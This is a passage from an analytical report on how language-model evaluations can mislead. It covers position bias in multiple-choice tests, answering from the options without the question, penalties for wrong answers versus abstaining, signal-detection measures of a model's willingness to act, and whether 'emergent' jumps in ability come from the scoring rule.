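The easiest remedy is to make each letter the correct answer equally often, so that a model gains nothing on average by choosing one letter more than the others when it guesses. The bias still lowers the model's score on questions it can answer better than chance but not reliably, and the other remedies are meant to recover those lost points.

| Remedy | Runs per question with four options | Main drawback |
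|---|---|---|
| Balance the key | 1 | The bias still affects individual answers |
| Remove the letters | 1 | Usually lowers accuracy |
| Rotate the options through every place and average | 4 | Combines four attempts, which can itself raise a score |
| Average over every possible order | 24 (120 with five options) | Too expensive for most tests |
| Estimate the preference on 5% of the questions and remove it from the rest | About 1.15 | Needs the probability of each letter |

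The last method, which Zheng and colleagues call PriDe, doesn't use the answer key. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its bias towards that letter multiplied by the probability it would give the option there without that bias. Suppose that, on a question with two options, a model gives A four times the probability of B when the right answer is at A, and equal probabilities when the right answer is at B. Multiplying the two ratios of A to B, 4 and 1, cancels the effect of the options' content, because the options have swapped places, and leaves the square of the bias. The bias towards A is therefore 2 to 1. Dividing it out shows that the model would favour the right answer by 2 to 1 in both orders.

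PriDe measures the preference by rotating the options on a few questions, then applies that estimate to all the others. It works less well if the preference differs between subjects. It also takes far more computation when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them by drawing 100 answers at a time.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, propose placing the right answer more often in positions the model seldom chooses. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a list with no content, then set each position's chance of holding the right answer in inverse proportion to how often the model chose it. In a preliminary test, they put the right answers only in the positions Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and its MMLU score fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

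Jeong and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the ordinary score was inflated, but the lower score is itself biased downward. Their full method has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model guesses A half the time and each of the other three letters a sixth of the time. Placing the right answers in exact inverse proportion to these guesses would put them at A in 10% of questions and at each other letter in 30%. The model would then guess right 20% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased guesser. With a balanced key, both would get 25%.

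Jeong and colleagues also report that removing the option letters or shuffling the options alone hardly changed Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, but doing both lowered it from 67.6% to 23.8%, about chance level. They conclude that the model could no longer use shortcuts. A fault in matching its answers to the shuffled options seems more likely, since each change did so little harm alone.

### Has position bias faded?

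Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested models on 899 questions from Chilean exams for teachers. They also gave some of the models four versions of the test, each with all the right answers at a single option, A, B, C or D. Several models did worse when the right answer was always D, though the experiment can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. On the ordinary test, the right answers were spread roughly evenly across the options, and scores were very close to the average of the four versions. Favoured positions therefore can't have inflated the ordinary scores by much. Those scores were 52% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% for GPT-4o and 88% for o3.

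The strongest evidence that the bias has faded comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension with five options per question. GPT-3.5 scored 149 out of 180, and GPT-4 scored 163. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 77 questions published after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, got every question right. GPT-5 missed one, which still converts to a score of 180.

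The perfect score involved a little luck. Kimi missed one question when Ku shuffled the options, and three when he told it to reply with only a letter. But when Ku shuffled the options in a larger set of 1,037 older questions, the results were very stable.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Answers that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 11 |
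| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B (small) | 56.7% | 57.5% | 308 |

The models could have seen the older questions in training, but GPT-5 did equally well on the new ones. It still got 95.5% of the older questions right without extended reasoning, so most of its score didn't depend on it.

Two results support Ku's claim that the small model's answers varied randomly. The model chose the five letters about equally often, and it gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% of questions even when the order stayed the same. Ku's own argument, that the model gained about as many points from the shuffling as it lost, is not enough by itself, because a model with a strong preference for one letter would also gain and lose about equally if the key were balanced both before and after shuffling. GPT-5 had only five changes in 1,037 questions, so it can have had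 almost no position bias.

Results differ when the question doesn't have a clear answer. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *CogBias* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and two large open models chose the first option on opinion questions about 78% of the time, against a chance rate of 36.8%. Some of that excess may reflect real preferences for the content of the first options, which the comparison with chance doesn't account for.

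Random ordering solves this problem and still reveals position biases in recent models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on policy choices. In two-option scenarios about arms control, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time over 6,704 runs, Claude chose it 54.7% of the time, and Gemini chose both options equally often. In another set of two-option scenarios, none of the three showed any preference.

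Some bias also remains on difficult questions that do have right answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose between proposed answers to questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose A too often and the last option far too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol had no reliable preference for or against A, but it still chose the last option too rarely.

Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 had answered D to 22 of 50 questions about scientific papers. He asked each question with the options in three different orders and took the majority answer, which raised the score from 42 to 46. The majority answers still included 20 Ds, and only four of the 50 were wrong, so D was the correct answer to at least 16 questions and the bias was smaller than it first seemed.

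Position bias has therefore almost disappeared on questions the best models can answer, but it persists on some questions where the content doesn't determine their choice. It is less clear whether the bias affects only questions they can't solve, because GPT-5 made about a dozen mistakes on Ku's 1,037 questions, too few to reveal a preference for any position. The bias lowered older models' scores on ordinary tests. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka raised scores by up to 8 points by correcting for it, so some of the gain from one generation to the next may come from losing the bias.

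### Choosing the right option without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) hid the questions and showed four open models only the options, after a few examples in the same form. They used three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU, and HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text. In 11 of 12 model-test combinations, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. Larger models tended to score higher, as they do when they can see the question.

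One weakness of HellaSwag is that people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Balepur and colleagues trained T5, a much older model, on the options alone. It got 72.1% on HellaSwag but only about chance level on ARC, so LLaMA-2's success on ARC must have come from something other than a simple pattern in the wording.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations:

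- **Memorised answers.** They showed the models the questions with blank, missing or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could answer. The models did barely better than the baseline, which makes exact memorisation an unlikely explanation.
- **Options that look right by themselves.** They had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than seeing all the options together, so the models were also comparing them.
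- **Guessing the question.** They asked the models to reconstruct the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly from the options.

In one example, the options were carbon deposits, volcanic materials, strike-slip faults and bowl-shaped craters. LLaMA-2 guessed that the question was about the result of an asteroid impact and chose the craters. The original question was about large meteoroids hitting the ground. Among 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 chose the right answer and invented a sensible question, 42% of the invented questions meant the same as the original.

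Balepur and colleagues therefore warn against dismissing every correct answer found without the question as a mere shortcut. They also treat models' scores without the question as an upper limit on how much the models exploit flaws in the options, because a model that can find an answer without the question may still use the question when it has one.

### Newer models find more in the options

Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam separates the ability to find answers without the question from position bias. He hid the question and put the right option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses only by position is right whenever the answer is in its chosen position, so its four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%. Any average above 25% must come from the content of the options.

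GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 points above the 25% expected by chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points above, and GPT-5.6 26.5 points above. Of the 18 models, 14 were within about 3 points of chance. A 16-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 on this exam could in principle come entirely from the options.

This skill has some connection to law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The first is the wording of the Civil Code, and a model that knows the code can recognise it. But the exam should test whether a candidate can apply the law to a question, and recognising a real rule is only part of that. Simpler cues don't explain the results. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and searching for the options in the text of Ukrainian legislation scored 12.8%.

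Ovcharov tried to repair the exam by removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone in at least five of eight random orders. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Haiku's score was below chance because the filter had kept questions it tended to get wrong. Filtering a test with an older model can therefore leave cues that a newer model can use, which biases the comparison in favour of the newer one.

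Another legal exam, LEXam, didn't have this problem. Its options are phrases like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing alone.

### Repairing the format

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice is a poor default for testing language models, since people seldom ask them to choose from a list. They first propose dropping the options and having the model write a short answer. This removes both position bias and clues in the options, but someone then has to judge whether differently worded answers are right, and "which of these is best" questions don't work without options. They also propose keeping the options and grading the model's explanation as well as its answer, which would expose right answers supported by bad reasoning.

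For tests that stay multiple-choice, Balepur and colleagues recommend borrowing from educational testing. The same person or program should write both the right and wrong options, to avoid the differences in style between them found in HellaSwag. Scoring can penalise wrong guesses. Faulty questions can be found with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each respondent's ability together with each question's difficulty. For example, if weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the answer key may be mistaken.

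They also recommend contrast sets, which are control items for multiple-choice tests. For example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and another asks what increases moisture. Both have the same two options, "the sun" and "rain", but different right answers, so a model that uses only the options will get one of the questions wrong.

In 2024, Balepur and Rudinger used such pairs to test models on common-sense questions and found none that ranked highly because of clues in the options. This supports the warning that a model able to answer from the options alone may not do so when it also sees the question. The models they tested came out well before GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.6 relies on the options when it also has the question.

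## Willingness to answer or act, measured apart from ability

A multiple-choice test usually forces a model to choose an answer. On an open question, a model can also say that it doesn't know, as GPT-4 often did about faux pas, so its score also depends on how sure it has to be before it answers. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, similarly has to decide before each action whether it is sure enough to act. This threshold for answering or acting is called the criterion in signal detection theory, and it can change from one model generation to the next while ability stays the same.

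### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

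Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and that this is one reason models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but the paper's survey of scoring rules doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to gain

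p − λ(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is the break-even confidence. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 points above 75%, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) The traditional penalty of 1/(k − 1) points on a question with k options has a break-even confidence of exactly 1/k, so a blind guesser neither gains nor loses on average.

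Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, a bold model will do best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right. A model told the penalty can adjust how readily it answers. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 100 for a wrong one, so a model following this rule should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

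### An older model that scores higher by guessing

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, compares two small reasoning models on this test, o4-mini and the next-generation gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted |
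|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older model is slightly more accurate. The next table shows the points per 100 questions when the same answers are scored with a penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
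| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

The two models tie when 24 − 75λ = 22 − 26λ, which gives a penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer and a break-even confidence of about 4%. The older model therefore scores higher only if the grader prefers an answer that is 96% likely to be wrong to no answer. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score lower than one that never answers, because each is wrong on more than half of the questions it attempts. Either model might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced a penalty.

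A penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking only if the models differ in how often they abstain. If every model answers every question, the penalised score is p − λ(1 − p), where p is accuracy and λ is the penalty per wrong answer, so the score always rises with accuracy. This explains why a penalty hardly changed the ranking in *Check The Scoreboard*.

The table doesn't show whether the newer model knows as much as the older one and is only more cautious, because nobody knows how gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered the 52% of questions it declined. If it had got 4% of those right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy, and a higher share would have put it ahead. To find out, a researcher has to run the same questions again and require an answer.

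A later experiment comes close to measuring willingness to answer apart from ability. It appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper. The notes accompanying its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, describe giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. Comparing the runs shows how many right answers a model loses when it becomes more cautious.

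OpenAI's models have not become steadily more cautious. *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI's announcement of its SimpleQA test, reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning helped them notice what they didn't know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of the time. On a different knowledge test, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026. But when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining nearly nine times out of ten, according to the website Live in the Future.

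Developers can also directly train a model's willingness to answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the usual method rewards right answers, gives nothing for abstaining and subtracts a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The penalty sets the confidence above which the model learns to answer, so each trained model has one fixed level of caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. A jump in accuracy or abstentions between two generations could therefore come from changing one training setting.

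### Four questions that need the same knowledge

Abstention rates show how willing a model is to answer, but only partly show its ability. FlipAct, the test by Dong and colleagues that includes the humidifier questions, measures both willingness and ability. Each question describes a physical situation, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise.

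The questions come in groups of four, called quads. A quad combines two tools that have opposite effects with two states that need opposite remedies. In this one, the tools are a blanket and an ice bath, and the numbers in brackets are steps of temperature, with 0 as normal.

| The person is | Tool | Afterwards | Evidence score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket (+1) | 0 | +1 | Yes |
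| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath (−2) | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath (−2) | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket (+1) | +3 | −1 | No |

As in the humidifier pair, the knowledge needed stays the same and the state decides the answer.

The evidence score is the number of steps by which the action brings the situation closer to normal. If v is the state and m is the tool's effect,

evidence score = |v| − |v + m|,

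and the right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. An ice bath for someone who is only slightly hot scores |1| − |1 − 2| = 0. It works in the right direction but leaves the person one step too cold, so the answer is "no".

Language models labelled the direction and strength of each tool, and the formula then produced the correct answers from those labels. Some of the labels are debatable. When another model relabelled a sample, it gave the same strength for only two-thirds of the tools, although it was never more than one step away. Dong and colleagues therefore altered the labels at random until about a quarter of the correct answers changed, and the tested models still ranked almost exactly as before.

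### Reading sensitivity and criterion from a curve

The main test has 1,880 questions with scores from −3 to +3. For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score E:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(E − τ))).

The slope a measures the model's sensitivity. At a slope of zero, the model answers "yes" equally often to helpful and harmful actions, and it separates them better when the curve is steeper. The criterion is the crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches 50%. When τ is positive, the model answers "yes" less than half the time to some actions that the evidence favours. Unlike c, τ has the same neutral point, zero, for every model.

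Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them with extended reasoning switched off. Within a family, larger models usually had higher sensitivity. The slope for Alibaba's Qwen3 family rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, though Qwen3.5 was an exception and peaked at 9 billion. The models' slopes correlated at about 0.7 with their d' on three of four other tests of when to act, which suggests that the slope measures a real ability.

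The criterion depended much less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria with opposite signs. The table compares them, along with two Qwen models of similar size. The approval rates are calculated from published figures and may be off by a point or two due to rounding.

| Model | Crossing point | Approved helpful actions | Approved other actions | Accuracy |
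|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small, January 2025 | +2.18 | 44% | 22% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2, June 2025 | −1.10 | 76% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | +0.14 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, February 2026 | +2.68 | 34% | 10% | 62% |

The later Mistral release gained only 3 points in accuracy, but it would have gained 32 on a test with only helpful actions and lost 26 on a test with only unhelpful ones. The newer Qwen model was 7 points less accurate than the older one, although their slopes were almost identical (0.57 and 0.58). The curves indicate that nearly all of this difference came from the criterion, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that the newer model was worse at deciding when to act.

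Extended reasoning had a similar effect on larger models. It raised sensitivity significantly only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several models with 8 billion or more, it mainly made the model more willing to act. The crossing point of Qwen3.5-27B fell from +2.67 to +1.57, while its slope hardly changed. For example, that model approved using a rivet gun to fix a joint that was coming apart, which it had rejected without reasoning.

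The curve is a convenient summary of the models' answers, but it doesn't fit them well. The answers depended on whether an action would help, but not on how much. In the median model, the share of "yes" answers was 13% to 17% for harmful actions and 43% to 52% for helpful ones, and it didn't rise steadily within either range. Actions that overshot the goal, like the ice bath for someone slightly hot, got 40%, close to the rate for helpful actions. A simple step from a low rate to a high one fits about as well as the curve.

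This makes the exact crossing point hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues could place it reliably within the range of scores for only 21 of the models they ran without reasoning. For 9 of those, the curve reaches 50% even though the model never said "yes" half the time at any score.

The crossing point also depends on sensitivity, because it is nearly proportional to c divided by d'. A model with c = +0.5 would have a crossing point of about +3.1 if its d' were 0.5 and about +1.5 if its d' were 1. Some of the apparent loss of caution in larger models therefore comes from their higher sensitivity. Dong and colleagues advise reading only the sign and rank of the crossing point. That seems right, since Qwen3-32B's was +0.14 in the main run and +1.05 when they repeated the same questions in a later run.

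### Reluctant to act, or just fond of "no"?

Of the 21 models, 18 had a positive crossing point. These models might have been reluctant to approve actions, or they might have preferred the word "no". To separate the two explanations, Dong and colleagues gave 16 models reversed questions in three wordings, asking whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it and whether it was a mistake. Reluctance to approve actions would favour "yes" on these questions, while a preference for the word "no" would not.

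Call the reluctance r and the preference for "no" b. If the answers to the reversed questions are recoded so that a positive crossing point still means reluctance to act, then

original crossing point = r + b

reversed crossing point = r − b.

Half the sum of the two crossing points gives r, the reluctance to act, and half their difference (original minus reversed) gives b, the preference for "no". For Google's gemma-2-27b, the crossing points were +2.50 on the original wording and an average of +3.10 on the reversed wordings, so r is +2.80 and b is −0.30. This model was reluctant to act. For Qwen3.5-27B, the crossing points were +3.07 and −3.41, so r is −0.17 and b is +3.24. It had almost no reluctance to act and a strong preference for "no".

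The seven-point drop from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3.5-27B therefore seems to come mostly from a tendency to answer "no". With the reversed questions, the same tendency would make Qwen3.5-27B look reckless, because answering "no" when asked whether an action is a mistake counts as approving it. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B behaved this way. The other twelve models remained reluctant after this correction, as did JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of a word and so cannot favor one answer word.

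However, reluctance on FlipAct isn't a general trait. A model that is reluctant to use blankets or ice baths in that test may still call software tools readily. A model's crossing point had almost no correlation with its c on three of the four other tests, and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models.

Dong and colleagues adjusted models' internal activity and then trained copies to imitate the adjusted versions. This moved the criterion of four models towards acting, without a significant change in sensitivity.

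### What further training does to the criterion

Ordinary training can also move the criterion, sometimes along with sensitivity. When Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on the right answers, accuracy on new FlipAct questions rose by 17 to 24 points, sensitivity increased, and the crossing points moved close to zero. Training a model on examples of good decisions may therefore change both its ability and its willingness.

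Laubrock also studied the criterion by measuring how much models react to being told how common each answer is. He repeated his test of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, using the six models before and after their further training. The prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

The stated share should change how readily a judge answers "AI". At 20%, the odds that a randomly chosen text is from an AI are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. An ideal judge who took the statement at face value would therefore multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, whatever the text looked like. (Laubrock treats this as a reference point rather than a standard that any sensible judge must meet.)

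Before the further training, all six models reacted too little, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4 on average. After it, five of them reacted too much, multiplying the odds by about 39 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, stayed at about 3.

These multipliers exaggerate the change, because the trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general and varied more from text to text. Relative to that variation, the stated share moved the untrained models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3. The wording also had a large effect. For the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, the multiplier fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the sentence mentioned the share of human texts first.

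Extreme probabilities after further training also appear in OpenAI's data. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. A comparison between an untuned model such as GPT-3 and a tuned successor may therefore involve a change in how strongly each reacts to hints in the prompt, including hints about which answer is common.

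Training can also shift the criterion more or less by accident. In another experiment, Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of authorship with random labels, from which the model couldn't learn anything about authorship. Three runs that differed only in their random seed still ended with values of c from −1.10, where the model leaned towards "AI", to +2.33, where it hardly ever gave that answer. Two releases of a model could therefore differ this much in criterion without the developer intending it.

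### When only the bias should change

Signal detection theory is useful here only if a shift in bias leaves d' roughly unchanged. Laubrock tested this by comparing each model's answers when the stated share was 20% with its answers when it was 80%, in 72 combinations of model, training stage, type of text and answer order. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards "AI".

In the other 24, the criterion didn't move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares. When answers are saturated like this, c stays near its limit, even though the model's inclination to say "AI" may have changed a great deal without changing the word it produced. With the plain prompt, 23 of 36 model and text combinations produced the same answer more than 95% of the time.

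Laubrock could still measure sensitivity in these cases because he calculated d' from the probabilities of the two answers, which varied even when the answers didn't. A researcher who sees only the words "human" or "AI" can't do this. If a model calls every text human, its measured d' will be about zero whether or not it can tell the texts apart, and a newer model with a more moderate criterion will seem to have gained the ability even if the older model had it too.

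The criterion, c, also depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average, and adding a sentence about the share of AI texts moved it by 0.42. Before its further training, OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order of the options and none with the other. A model's value of c therefore means little without the exact prompt.

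Sensitivity (d') also shifted when the stated share changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The shift was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons without saturated answers, the criterion moved reliably every time and d' only three times, by 0.10 on average. These shifts in d' are small compared with its rise of more than 2 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on nested beliefs, but not compared with the average loss of 0.34 that Laubrock attributes to further training. He therefore averaged d' over both answer orders and used identical prompts whenever he compared models before and after that training.

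## Whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring rule

Signal detection theory describes a model's answers, but a researcher still has to turn them into a score, and some scoring rules make steady progress look sudden. This possibility is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which began with models of different sizes but applies equally to successive GPT releases.

### Scores that stay at chance and then rise

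In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They plotted scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. For an emergent ability, the score stays near chance up to some amount of compute, then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the line from the smaller models.

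Several of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. In one, the model must add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. In others, it must unscramble words or answer questions in Persian.

| Test | First model clearly above chance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion |
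| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher, from DeepMind | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (judging what a word means in a sentence) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last example shows that a score at chance isn't enough to tell whether an ability is out of reach for a type of model or would appear in a larger one. When the largest GPT-3 failed Word in Context, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a larger model, later passed the test without the major changes they had proposed.

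The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. Wei and colleagues expect it to fall with better training data, and instruction tuning raised PaLM's score on nested beliefs from 59% to 84% with no change in size. The choice of questions matters too. TruthfulQA selected its questions against GPT-3, which put that model at a disadvantage, but that selection can't fully explain the jump because the smaller Gopher models also scored at chance.

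### The argument from harsh scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities may be a mirage created by the choice of score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly with scale. Their main example was GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how many corrections it needed, instead of by whether it was exactly right, performance improved steadily rather than jumping.

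Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

Each model in this invented series gets one more digit right than the one before. Under exact match, the gains are 3, 14 and 42 points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because the weakest model would score zero on a 100-sum test about 78% of the time.

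Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer was improving even among small models whose scores were still at chance. They nevertheless thought that a lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there are no half-right answers to credit. And if a model's final answers improve because its reasoning has improved, that still doesn't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly became better than chance.

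The point about choosing an option is weaker than it seems, because a multiple-choice score also has a threshold. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If the probability of the right option rises steadily from 10% to 45% while a wrong option stays at 40%, the model gets the question wrong until the right option passes 40%. However, the score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same time, and the argument about scoring doesn't explain why they would.

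In a later reply, Du and colleagues (2024) claimed that test scores become predictable only after a model's error at predicting text falls below a certain level, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). If that is right, some jumps come from the models' training and would remain under a different scoring rule.

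### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

The three researchers who made the mirage argument qualified their earlier optimism about smoother scores in a 2024 paper with six others. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to find where its relationship with training compute breaks down. They used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve well-known tests.

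The calculation starts with the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write next. The researcher then discards everything except the listed options and calculates the right option's share of the remaining probability. The model gets a point if that share is larger than any other option's. The table applies these steps to an invented question with two options.

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Right option's share | Score |
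|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3% | 40% | 0 |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 45% | 40% | 53% | 1 |

The probabilities of the right and wrong options both rise tenfold from the small model to the medium one. The medium model has learned to reply with one of the listed options but is no better at choosing between them. To predict the score, a researcher therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

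Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely results on each question of ARC Challenge, a science test, correlated with training compute within a model family. When they used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, the correlation was that high on about 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability of each option, did not restore it.

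These results also complicate the evidence for smooth progress. Harsh measures can hide progress, but smooth measures can also mislead, by showing progress in an ability that hasn't changed. In the table, the probability of the right option is much higher for the medium model than for the small one, although neither can answer the question. Something similar could happen when a model learns to reply "true" or "false" on a test like MoToMQA.

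The correlations are for single questions, and averages are steadier. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tests.

### Sixteen right answers for one point

Kosinski's false-belief test is much harsher than a five-digit sum, since a model must give 16 right answers to get credit for one task. If the answers were independent and equally difficult, a model with accuracy p on each would solve a share p¹⁶ of the tasks. As an illustration, this report uses that formula to calculate the accuracy per answer, shown below, from the published scores.

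| Model | Tasks solved | Implied accuracy per answer | Implied errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 5% | 82.9% | 17 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, ChatGPT-3.5 | 20% | 90.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 98.2% | 2 |

On these assumptions, gains of 7.5 and 7.8 points in accuracy per answer produced gains of 15 and 55 points in tasks solved. GPT-4's jump disappears if we measure progress by accuracy per answer, but not if we measure it by the implied error rate, which fell by less than half in the first step and by about four-fifths in the second.

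The same rule hides differences among weak models. A model that gets 70% of individual answers right would solve a task about once in 300 attempts, so it would usually get none of the 40 tasks right. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models all scored zero, so we can't tell from these scores whether they were guessing or had made substantial progress toward passing.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a fixed habit produces several errors in the same task. A respondent who knows what is in the bag but always assumes Sam is wrong about it gets six of the 16 answers wrong. If davinci-003 had failed 80% of the tasks in this way, its accuracy per answer would have been 70%. If it had made only one mistake in each failed task, its accuracy would have been 95%. For GPT-4, the figures are 91% and 98%. If both models failed in the same way, the 55-point gap between them could therefore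 reflect a difference in accuracy per answer of about 21 points or only 3.

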